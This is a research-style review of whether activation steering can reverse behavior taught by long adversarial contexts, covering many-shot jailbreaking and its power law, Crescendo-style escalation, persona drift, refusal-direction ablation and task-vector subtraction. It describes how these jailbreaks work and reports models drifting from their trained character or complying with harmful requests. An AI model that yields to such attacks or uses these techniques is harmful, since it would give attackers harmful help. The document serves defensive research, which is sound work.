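# Can steering a model's activations undo behavior learned from long adversarial contexts?

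## What long contexts do to a model and what an activation intervention is

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs, without retraining it. A model's context is the text it processes before it answers, including instructions, documents, examples and the conversation so far. Some long contexts lead a model to do things it would otherwise refuse, or to drift from the helpful character its developers trained into it. Based on the evidence so far, steering can prevent this drift in some conversations, but when the context contains many harmful examples, it tends to delay the harmful behavior instead of preventing it. Nobody has yet shown an intervention that works at the longest contexts, preserves ordinary learning from context and withstands an attacker who knows about it.

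### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (80 of them in the larger Llama 3.3 70B), and each layer adds something to them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work at token position i as two additions:

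x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on each position separately. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

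Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so every earlier token may shape the activations for a question at the end of a 100,000-token prompt. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Any effect of the context on the model must therefore be in the activations, which a developer can change. This is the basic reason to try steering, but it leaves open whether the effect is in one place or along one direction.

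In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior that comes from examples in the prompt, called shots. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) describe a model that sees a list of English words with their French translations and then translates the next English word into French. Users rely on this ability for summarization, arithmetic and tasks nobody trained the model on. The size of the context window limits how many shots fit in a prompt, and over 2023 the longest windows grew from around 4,000 tokens to 10 million.

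### Three kinds of long adversarial context

The simplest kind of long adversarial context contains hundreds of examples of bad behavior. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used a model without harmlessness training to write compliant answers to harmful questions. They shuffled the question-answer pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and put the question they wanted answered at the end. With enough of these answers in its context, the target model continued the pattern, even though it had written none of them. The attack grows more effective as the number of examples increases, following a power law, as does in-context learning on harmless tasks.

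Other attacks escalate gradually. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) introduced Crescendo, which starts with an innocuous question and builds each new request on the model's last answer. In one example, where no single turn looks alarming, the user asks what the Finns used for defense in the Winter War, then about homemade defenses, then about Molotov cocktails, and then how they made them.

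That example comes from Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, a Microsoft study of what such a conversation does to activations. They studied Llama 3 8B and a version hardened by circuit breakers, a training method that pushes the model's internal representation of harmful content away from its original form. They trained classifiers on activations from single prompts to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the classifiers were over 99% accurate on unseen single prompts. Then they took the final, harmful answer from each of five successful Crescendo attacks and fed it back in, preceded by varying numbers of the earlier turns. Although the answer's tokens stayed the same, the classifiers generally labeled fewer of them harmful as more earlier turns were included, and the sharpest drop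 usually came with the first added turn.

Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded against the hardened model 54.2% of the time, whereas the developers of circuit breakers had measured an average of 3.8% for single-prompt attacks. Five conversations is a small sample, and the classifiers were trained only on single prompts, so "harmless" here means harmless according to a boundary fitted to different data. But a defender who builds a steering vector from single prompts and applies it to conversations faces the same mismatch. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) similarly concludes that, in detection, a score for one prompt cannot capture intent that an attacker has spread over several turns.

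Persona drift is a gradual move away from the model's trained assistant character. It can happen without an attacker, during an emotional or philosophical conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models talk with simulated users. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with coding and writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness. Drift can also happen quickly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found it within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

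Companion products have a related problem because their personas are roles assigned by a company. Wu (2026), in *Best Friends, Not Forever*, ran 2,008 synthetic conversations across 27 such personas and four models, and no model reliably kept its persona. A questionnaire and a turn-by-turn reading of the same models' behavior gave conflicting results, so the amount of drift found depends partly on the measurement method. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses the wider problem, describing updates for cases where risk emerges over the course of a conversation.

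### From two averages to a steering vector

Most steering vectors come from a subtraction. Researchers run the model on a set of prompts, A, that brings out some behavior and on a contrasting set, B, that does not. They record the activations at a chosen layer and take the difference of the means:

v = (average activation on A) − (average activation on B)

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose A contains two prompts on which the model complies with harmful requests, with activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and B contains two on which it refuses, with activations (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so their difference is v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8), which keeps only the direction. We find how far an activation extends along u by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. For a new activation (6, 3),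 this gives 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. The average of A extends 7.8 along u and the average of B extends 2.8, so the new activation is closer to compliance.

Finding a usable vector in practice takes more searching. Arditi and colleagues computed candidate vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, one for every layer at each of several token positions, and kept the candidate that performed best on another 32 of each.

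The most common way to use v is to add a fixed multiple of it to every activation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) calls the multiplier m, and a negative m pushes against the behavior. With m = −1, the activation (6, 3) becomes (3, −1), and its component along u falls from 6 to 1. Ablation removes the component entirely. Subtracting 6u, which is (3.6, 4.8), from the original activation leaves (2.4, −1.8), whose component along u is 0. A developer can also set a permitted range for the component and subtract only the excess. With an upper limit of 4, this means subtracting 2u, which leaves (4.8, 1.4). Lu and colleagues call this kind of restriction activation capping, though they use a lower limit because their direction points toward the desired character.

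The differences show up when the same settings meet other activations. Here is the component along u for an ordinary prompt at (2, 1), the activation above, and an imagined very long attack at (12, 16):

| Operation | Ordinary prompt | Short attack | Very long attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Add −1 × v | −3 | 1 | 15 |
| Ablate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict to at most 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

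The fixed multiple overshoots on the ordinary prompt and barely reduces the value for the long attack. Raising the strength to m = −4 would bring the long attack's value down to 0 but send the ordinary prompt's to −18. Such overshooting has visible effects. When Arditi and colleagues added a refusal vector to Gemma 7B, the model declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation works on a push of any size but also removes whatever legitimate use the model had for that direction. The restriction has the advantage of leaving the ordinary prompt unchanged, but someone has to choose the limit.

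All of this assumes that a long context pushes activations along v. For convenience, I chose the imagined attack at (12, 16) to lie exactly on that line.

A shift along one direction like that is easy to subtract, but real contexts may also move activations in other directions. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) steered Llama 3.2 1B against its refusal direction until it answered harmful questions, then tried to reach the same internal state without steering, using prompts with 1 to 64 harmful demonstrations. With 32 and 64 demonstrations, the unsteered model also answered harmful questions. Yet the more demonstrations the prompt contained, the further its activations were from the steered ones, and the team concluded that the two methods work by different mechanisms. Distance is a crude measure, since a long prefix changes an activation in many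 ways unrelated to refusal, so demonstrations might still lower the refusal component. Even so, subtracting a vector may not reverse all the changes the context made.

### Who controls what

Steering requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model. The attacker usually has only text access. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) describe this arrangement in *Steering Externalities*. The developer fixes the steering vector, and the attacker cannot see activations or change the vector but can send a prompt, read the answer and revise the prompt. Text access also varies. The standard many-shot attack needs a programming interface that accepts invented turns of dialogue, which Anil and colleagues note that consumer chat applications did not allow.

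Steering doesn't protect a model with open weights, because an attacker who runs the model can turn the steering off. The attacker can also edit the weights so that the model never writes to its refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues did with little loss of general ability. Steering is therefore a defense only for models that a company hosts. Yet most of the public evidence about it comes from open models, because those are the only ones whose internals outside researchers can access.

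Mishra and colleagues prove that, under practical assumptions, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the steered activations is zero. The activations that prompts can produce form a countable set of points in a continuous space, and shifting one point by a steering vector almost never lands on another. The proof does not exclude a close match, and an attacker does not need one, because any prompt that gets a harmful answer is enough. Text attacks and steering can give very different results on the same model. When the team forced replies to begin with "Here", the attack worked on over 90% of harmful prompts with the standard Llama 3 8B but never on a specially hardened version. Steering the hardened version succeeded 91% of the time.

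### Four tests

Four questions apply to every intervention:

- Longest contexts: does it still work when the context is as long as the model accepts?
- Growth rate: does it slow the rate at which extra context strengthens the attack?
- Benign in-context learning: can the model still learn from harmless examples in its prompt?
- Adaptive attacker: does it hold against someone who knows about it and designs the attack accordingly?

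A defense can do well at a few hundred shots without changing the growth rate. Safety training did roughly this in the experiments of Anil and colleagues: the attack was less effective at first, but each further shot helped it as much as before. If a defense makes an attack need ten times as many shots, an experiment that stops early will make the defense look completely successful. A low growth rate doesn't guarantee safety either, because if a model already complies with one shot in its prompt, further shots can't make it much more compliant. A trend from short prompts also may not continue, so only a test at full length can show what happens there. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that, under malicious instructions, models were vulnerable at 512 to 1,024 tokens, after which the attack's success declined and then rebounded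 near the maximum length.

Breaking the ability an attack uses is an easy way to stop it. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's announcement of the attack, notes that a shorter context window would prevent it entirely but deprive users of the benefits of long inputs. Steering can also damage a useful ability while stopping an attack, and the damage is less obvious. Ackerman and Panickssery found that their vectors either did too little or disturbed normal in-context processing along with the attack.

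Good results on the other three tests may not hold against an attacker who adapts, because those tests usually use a fixed set of prompts. With the limit of 4 in the toy example, the attacker would look for wording that gets a harmful answer while the component stays at 3.9. For persona drift, growth means movement per turn of conversation, and benign learning includes playing a role that the user has good reason to request. The adaptive test matters there only if someone tries to cause the drift.

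## Many-shot jailbreaking and its power law

In April 2024, Anil and colleagues made the first thorough measurements of many-shot jailbreaking, testing the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Their prompts contained up to 256 shots. Some prompts ended with harmful requests, for example about weapons or disinformation. Others ended with yes-or-no questions that probe for traits like psychopathy, or with harmless questions that a model might answer with an insult.

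Most of the detailed results are for Claude 2.0. For the harmful requests, a classifier that had matched 98% of 2,000 hand-made labels judged this percentage of the answers harmful:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 64 | 14 | 37 | 33 | 31 |
| 128 | 29 | 51 | 64 | 40 |
| 205 | 39 | 73 | 68 | 57 |

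The team reports that the attack doesn't work with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" is too strong for violent and hateful requests, most of which still failed at 205 shots. But success rates were still rising in every category, and the team saw no plateau in prompts of up to about 70,000 tokens. Other behaviors took fewer shots. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 shots, and about 128 were enough for all five models to adopt the psychopathic answers.

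The attack could work even when the examples didn't match the final question. On questions about deception, examples from every other category worked about as well as matching ones, though examples only of discrimination failed. In most other categories a mismatch weakened the attack, but more examples still helped. The model therefore seems to learn something broader than how to answer one type of question, perhaps a general readiness to comply. This is mildly encouraging for steering, because a general disposition is more likely to lie along one direction than a collection of topic-specific habits is.

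### The fitted law

Success rates are a poor guide when a model nearly always refuses. If an attack fails 500 times out of 500 with 4 shots and again with 8, nobody can tell whether the extra shots helped. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, whether or not it went on to write it. They took the negative logarithm of this probability, so a lower number means the model is closer to giving the answer. Averaged over many questions, the results fit a power law:

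expected negative log-probability = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, C sets how hard the attack is at the start, α sets how quickly more shots make it easier, and K is a floor that holds for any number of shots. If K is zero, taking logarithms gives log C − α log n, which is a straight line on log-log axes with intercept log C and slope −α.

Suppose C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 (invented numbers). With 4 shots, n^(−α) is 1/2, so the negative log-probability is 8 × 1/2 = 4 and the probability is e^(−4), or about 2%. Each fourfold increase in shots halves the negative log-probability, so it falls to 2 at 16 shots, 1 at 64 and 0.5 at 256. The corresponding probabilities are about 14%, 37% and 61%.

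Now add three imaginary defenses. One doubles C, one halves α, and one introduces a floor of K = 2 (with C lowered to 6, so that the curve starts from the same place). The table gives the negative log-probability, where higher is safer:

| Shots | No defense | C doubled | α halved | Floor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.7 | 5 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
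| 256 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Doubling C only delays the attack, because the attacker can still reach every value in the undefended column with four times as many shots. For example, 1,024 shots now work as well as 256 did before. Halving α squares the number of shots the attacker needs, so 16 becomes 256 and 256 becomes 65,536. Only an α of zero would stop the growth completely. With the floor, the probability keeps growing but never exceeds e^(−2), about 14%.

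Doubling C would look like the best of the three defenses in an evaluation that stopped at 4 shots, but it ties with halving α at 16 shots and is the worst of the three by 64.

How much raising C delays the attack depends on α. Doubling C multiplies the required number of shots by 2^(1/α), which is 4 in the example but 1,024 if α is 0.1. Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept might be enough for models with a fixed context window, but they worry that attackers can lower it again. When they combined many-shot prompts with another known jailbreak, harmful answers became more likely at every length they tested. Halving C divides the required number of shots by the same factor of 2^(1/α).

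The power-law fit breaks down at zero shots, where n^(−α) is infinite, so an appendix gives a variant, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, that levels off for small n. The measured quantity is a sum over every token of an answer. In the insult experiments it was above 100, which means the chance of that exact insult was negligible even when the model was insulting users most of the time. The curve is therefore useful for comparing growth rates, but measuring how often the model misbehaves requires success rates.

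The power law also may not hold beyond the context lengths at which it has been tested. Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced it on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 shots, but *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* reports that attack success fell and then recovered in tests of up to 128,000 tokens, a pattern that no single power law can fit.

### Harmless tasks and the shared-mechanism argument

The evidence that harmless in-context learning follows the same kind of law comes from the base model underlying Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues gave it growing numbers of examples from six question-answering datasets, covering subjects such as trivia, logic and common sense. (Bigelow and colleagues have since explained such curves as Bayesian updating.)

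Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. This pattern may not hold generally, but if it does, the most capable models would also be the easiest to corrupt through their context, which is worrying. An appendix gives results for an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A formula with the same exponent for every size fitted those results well, with size only moving the curve up or down, but it did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

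The team inferred from the matching curves that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning probably work through similar mechanisms. They argue that if the same circuits produce both, blocking the attack without damaging useful learning may be hard. This would be a serious problem for steering, because a vector that cancelled the effect of 200 harmful examples would tend to cancel the effect of 200 translation examples as well.

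The argument is plausible, but matching curves are weak evidence for it because a power law can arise in more than one way. The team's own theoretical appendix describes two separate ways in a simplified transformer where one attention head collects information from all the shots.

The first comes from averaging. The head averages one vector per shot, and with few shots the average depends heavily on which ones are in the prompt. With n shots, its variance is proportional to 1/n. Later layers respond nonlinearly to the average, so this variance shifts the expected success rate by an amount that also shrinks as 1/n. The second comes from dilution. The head also puts some attention on the marker at the start of the text. If the marker gets as much attention as one shot, its share is 1/(n + 1), which is 20% with 4 shots and 1% with 99.

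Both routes lead to a power law with an exponent of 1. If noise in an average and dilution of attention can produce the same curve within one toy model, then the same curve on two tasks can't establish that they use the same circuit. (Different exponents wouldn't prove separate circuits either, since one circuit could learn some tasks faster than others.)

A better test is to disable part of a model and see what stops working. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) comes closer to this. It pruned models (removed selected weights) and then attacked them with 0 to 256 shots. The intact models gave more harmful answers as the number of shots rose. The pruned models' answers were less harmful than those, most clearly at the low and high ends of the range.

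This suggests that writing a harmful answer requires some ability beyond following examples, and that a developer might be able to remove that ability. It doesn't show that the two abilities are fully separable, which would also require a pruned model to learn from harmless examples as well as it did before.

The shared-mechanism argument is a reason to check every defense for damage to ordinary learning, but it doesn't establish that the damage is unavoidable. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes the specific mechanism of the attack as unexplained.

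### What training did to the intercept and the exponent

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, so an obvious defense to try is more of that training. Anil and colleagues tracked the power law through supervised learning, where the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, where it gets rewards for them. Both of these standard training stages raised the intercept without reducing the exponent.

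They then trained models on the attack itself. For the supervised version, they collected harmless answers to prompts containing up to 10 shots, in every combination of harmful and benign examples, and tested the trained model with up to 30 shots. The intercept rose again, while the exponent for harmful answers barely changed. For the reinforcement learning version, they took a smaller Claude model and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots. The result was much the same. Raising the floor K would also have helped, but it did not change significantly in either case. Anil and colleagues wrote in their announcement of the work that this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

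The supervised training flattened the slope only for examples of harmless behavior. Adding more of them to the prompt no longer made harmless answers more likely, because the model had already learned to give such answers. Adding more harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely.

These experiments are fairly small to support a conclusion about contexts of all lengths. They trained on 10 shots and tested on 30, far fewer than 256, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a different training recipe might do better. Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the slope on Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning, and the model could still do a harmless in-context task afterwards, so the 2024 result is best read as a finding about the training methods of the time.

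### A warning in the prompt

In the 2024 study, Anil and colleagues' simplest and most effective defense was to place a short warning before and after the incoming prompt, telling Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. On deception requests with 205 shots, this cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The rate also stayed low for shorter attacks, down to 8 shots.

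A related defense did much worse. The team put 20 examples of the model refusing harmful questions before the attack, and the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. This isn't very surprising, since the attack contained 205 examples of compliance. The defender could add more refusals as attacks get longer, but the team considered that impractical.

The warning appears to do well on the first of the four tests, at least up to the longest attack the team tried. The evidence on the second is only indirect, because the team reported success rates for the warning but no fitted slope. They left the question of how much the warning degrades ordinary use for future work, and they did not test an attack designed to get around it. Still, the warning is a demanding baseline for steering. Anyone who hosts a model can add two paragraphs of text without touching its activations, so a steering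 defense is worth the trouble only if it beats the warning or at least adds protection when combined with it.

### Where current models stand

Many-shot jailbreaking still works on some widely used models and fails almost completely on others. The most direct recent evidence comes from He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, who ran the plain 256-shot attack as a baseline for comparison with a method of their own. They averaged the results over two sets of harmful requests:

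| Model | Success of the 256-shot attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0% |

The spread doesn't follow the models' age, since GPT-4o, from 2024, also scored 0%. It doesn't obviously follow general capability either, because two open-weight models did far better than Claude and Gemini.

Automatic judges can inflate numbers like these. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* points out that Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, may count an answer as a success when the model has only repeated material from the hundreds of harmful exchanges in its prompt. Llama Guard's scores make up a quarter of He and Li's average. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5 their three judges gave rates of 64%, 68% and 71%, so one lenient judge seems unlikely to explain the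 result.

The zeros are harder to interpret because He and Li tested only 256-shot prompts and could see only the models' outputs. OpenAI may have flattened the slope, raised the intercept so far that 256 shots are not enough, or added an external filter that recognizes the attack. Any of these would produce a 0%, but a longer prompt would be likely to succeed only in the second case. Distinguishing them would take tests at several lengths, preferably with access to the model's probabilities.

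The success of many-shot jailbreaking also varies by model in older comparisons. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports a 12.5% success rate for the attack on a Mistral model but describes it as highly effective on Gemini Flash.

AI laboratories' reports mostly cover a different kind of long context, conversations that turn harmful step by step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes tests in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers toward a harmful goal. Its table of contents lists no separate many-shot test. In the simulated conversations, the model did about as well as its predecessor overall, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Reviewers noticed that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed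 limits it had already set. Anthropic identifies this as an area for further work.

Added text helped, as it had with the 2024 warning. The system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, which includes safety instructions, improved the multi-turn results and raised the share of harmless responses to single harmful requests from 94.7% to 99.5%. Anthropic has since released a successor, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

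Jailbreaks in multi-turn conversations aren't always caused by the accumulated context. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in five adversarial conversations each. Four of the fifteen ended in a jailbreak, and three of those happened in the first round, before any context had built up. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first, then complied after the attacker reframed the request. Fifteen conversations are too few to rank the models, but they show why a test of long-context effects needs a short-context comparison. Without one, researchers could credit a steering defense with undoing an effect that the context never had.

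Results for one model version or type of harm also carry over poorly to others. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran many kinds of automated attacks and found that robustness improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then mostly fell back with Fable 5.1. Confirmed harmful answers rose from 620 for Fable 5 to 1,282 for Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 faced half as many families of attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the safety organization FAR.AI's website, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes this to companies concentrating on a small set of dangerous requests.

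## Extracting what the context taught as a vector and subtracting it

If a context changes a model's behavior by changing its activations, the most direct defense is to identify that change and subtract it. Research on ordinary in-context learning makes this look promising, because a single vector can often replace a whole list of examples. Subtraction has also stopped many kinds of short jailbreak. But a many-shot attack's demonstrations remain in the prompt, so the model can attend to them again after the subtraction.

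### Three ways to turn examples into a vector

The idea goes back to Hendel, Geva and Globerson's *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). Their prompts listed pairs such as "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green" and ended with a query, "Corn →". To extract a vector, they replaced the real query with a dummy one, "Plum", so that the vector couldn't contain the answer. They ran the model up to a middle layer and saved the activation at the final arrow, which they called the task vector. ("Task vector" can also mean the difference between two models' weights.) Then they gave the model "Corn →" without the example pairs and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the saved one.

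The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers and models of up to 30 billion parameters. The vector preserved around 80–90% of the accuracy achieved with demonstrations in the prompt, whereas models with neither reached only 10–20%. Vectors from different demonstrations of the same task also clustered together, so they seem to represent the task more than the particular examples.

A task vector copies the whole activation, including parts irrelevant to the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts that carry the task. Each layer divides its attention step among several heads, which work separately. The team shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task. Then, one head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts and measured how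 much more likely the right answer became. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect to get the function vector.

Adding the vector extracted from selected heads to prompts without demonstrations raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Adding the average activation of the whole layer raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%, so the choice of heads mattered a great deal.

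Both methods were built for tasks with a short correct answer. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *In-context Vectors* to change the tone and safety of a model's output. They took pairs of sentences, such as a toxic comment and a polite paraphrase, and recorded the activations at the last token of each sentence in every layer. The in-context vector is the main direction in which the pairs differ (their first principal component). They added a small multiple of this vector to every token's activation at every layer, then rescaled each activation to its original length.

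With five such pairs in the prompt, Falcon-7B's share of toxic paraphrases fell from 80% to 73%. The vector from the same number of pairs reduced it to 35%, but the paraphrases were less similar to the reference texts.

Liu and colleagues also used the method as an attack. Using five demonstrations of harmful compliance, they tested Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 100 harmful requests. Putting the demonstrations in the prompt succeeded 44% of the time, while the vector succeeded 50% of the time at a low strength and 99% at twice that strength. This is the most encouraging of the three results for a defense, because one direction per layer can carry the effect of a few harmful demonstrations, and even exceed it.

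Liu and colleagues also subtracted a vector for "positive" tone, and Falcon-7B then paraphrased praise of a photo as dislike of it. However, they showed this only in sample outputs, and the prompt contained no demonstrations of positive tone for the subtraction to counteract.

### Where one vector is not enough

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared all three kinds of vector on harder tasks, extracting each from eight demonstrations. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

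| Task | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | 0 | 100 | 88 | 51 | 0 |
| Translation | 2 | 71 | 53 | 64 | 2 |
| Reversing a sequence | 0 | 48 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Removing duplicates | 0 | 38 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| School mathematics | 38 | 80 | 41 | 42 | 40 |

Task and function vectors recover much of the benefit of demonstrations on simple tasks, but almost none when the answer depends on the details of the input. There are exceptions, such as removing duplicates, where the function vector reached 57% with Qwen3 8B, compared with 77% for the demonstrations. In-context vectors did badly on nearly all of these tasks, which suggests that they suit styles and attitudes better than procedures.

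In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for some of these failures. They conjecture that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from the original ones. In their simplified transformer, a single demonstration can only support a rank-one map, a matrix that sends every input to a multiple of the same vector.

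Such a map can't handle most tasks that run in both directions, such as turning "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". Suppose W takes x to y and y back to x. Since both results are multiples of one vector, y must equal cx for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. The map can therefore only copy or negate. Llama-7B's results largely matched this prediction. On swapping upper and lower case, it scored 100% with ten demonstrations but 55% with the task vector. The vector did far better on copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), the two exceptions the theory allows.

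"One demonstration" describes the kind of map here, not its strength. On grammatical tasks, Llama-13B reached 85% with a task vector alone and 56% with one real demonstration.

These limits probably matter less for a defense than the table suggests. Complying with harmful requests is closer to an attitude than to reversing a sequence, and the 99% result on Vicuna shows that a vector can induce compliance. A defender also needs to remove only enough of what the demonstrations taught for the model to refuse, so the vector doesn't have to reproduce all of it.

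A more serious problem is that the information used to build the vector is spread across the whole context, so a defender who removes the finished vector leaves that information in place. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a Google DeepMind study of Gemma 3 models, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted task vectors from prompts with up to 32 demonstrations. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, the vectors improved with more demonstrations. The other two tasks involved counting, and there the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32 demonstrations gave. Usable vectors formed mainly at the token just before an answer, but a simple classifier could tell which task the prompt was teaching from activations throughout it.

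### Why subtracting is harder than adding

Nearly all of these tests add a vector to a prompt that contains no demonstrations. A defense has to subtract a vector from a prompt that may contain hundreds of them, and the success of adding doesn't show that subtracting will work.

Suppose a defender subtracts the vector at layer 16 of a 32-layer model, at the last token before the answer. Attention in each of the remaining 16 layers can still collect information from the demonstrations. After the model writes the first token of its answer, every layer attends to the demonstrations again at that new token. If the defender subtracts the vector only once, the signal may return by the second word.

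The defender could subtract at every new token and every layer instead, but would then have to know how much to subtract in each place. A formula from Xiong and colleagues shows why no fixed amount is right. For any attention head,

u = w·u′ + b

Here u is the head's output, and u′ is what the output would be if the head couldn't attend to the demonstrations. The share of the head's attention that goes to the rest of the prompt is w, and b is what the head collects from the demonstrations. The formula is exact for each input. Liu and colleagues had started from a similar split but replaced it with a fixed shift.

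Suppose a head outputs a single number, with w = 0.2 and b = 6 (invented values). For a question with u′ = 10, the output is 0.2 × 10 + 6 = 8, so the demonstrations lowered it by 2. For a question with u′ = 20, the output is 10, so they lowered it by 10. The average shift is −6. Subtracting this average from the two outputs gives 14 and 16, but the correct values are 10 and 20.

More demonstrations make this worse, because they tend to draw attention away from the question. If w falls to 0.02 and b stays the same, the two outputs are 6.2 and 6.4. The question is still in the residual stream, but this head's output now barely depends on it. To recover u′, the defender would have to subtract b and divide by w, which multiplies any error in b by 50. The defender could instead stop every head from attending to the demonstrations, but that amounts to deleting them from the prompt, along with any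 useful examples among them.

Xiong and colleagues' method of replaying both w and b did much better than the vectors in the table (52% on reversing a sequence, for example). It got worse on two of three tasks when they extracted it from large sets of demonstrations, and they suspect this was because w approached zero. When they replayed only the additive part on Qwen3 4B, translation accuracy fell from 67% to zero. An ordinary task vector still reached 44% on the same model and task, so a fixed vector can work without following the formula. However, it works by overwriting an activation, while subtraction leaves most of the old activation in place.

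There is some direct evidence that attention can rebuild a removed signal. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) describes an attention head that, at the final colon of a prompt, copies information from all the earlier colons. Each earlier colon holds a task vector, and the head combines these into a new one. Disabling the head sharply reduced accuracy. If a defender subtracted the signal only from the current token, at a layer before this head, the head would probably restore it. But the head is in layer 6, so a subtraction in the middle layers would come after it.

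The best evidence on the other side comes from Hendel and colleagues, who showed LLaMA 7B demonstrations of one task and injected the vector for another while the demonstrations were still in the prompt. When the demonstrations were of finding the next letter, which the model normally got right 92% of the time, the vector for capital letters made it produce the capital 77% of the time. When they were of the past tense, the vector for "-ing" forms made it produce the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations, but this mostly did not return the model to the original task.

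This supports steering, but a many-shot attack differs in two ways. The injected vector gave the model another task, while subtraction only removes one. The answers were also one token long, so there were no later tokens at which the model could attend to the demonstrations again, whereas a harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens.

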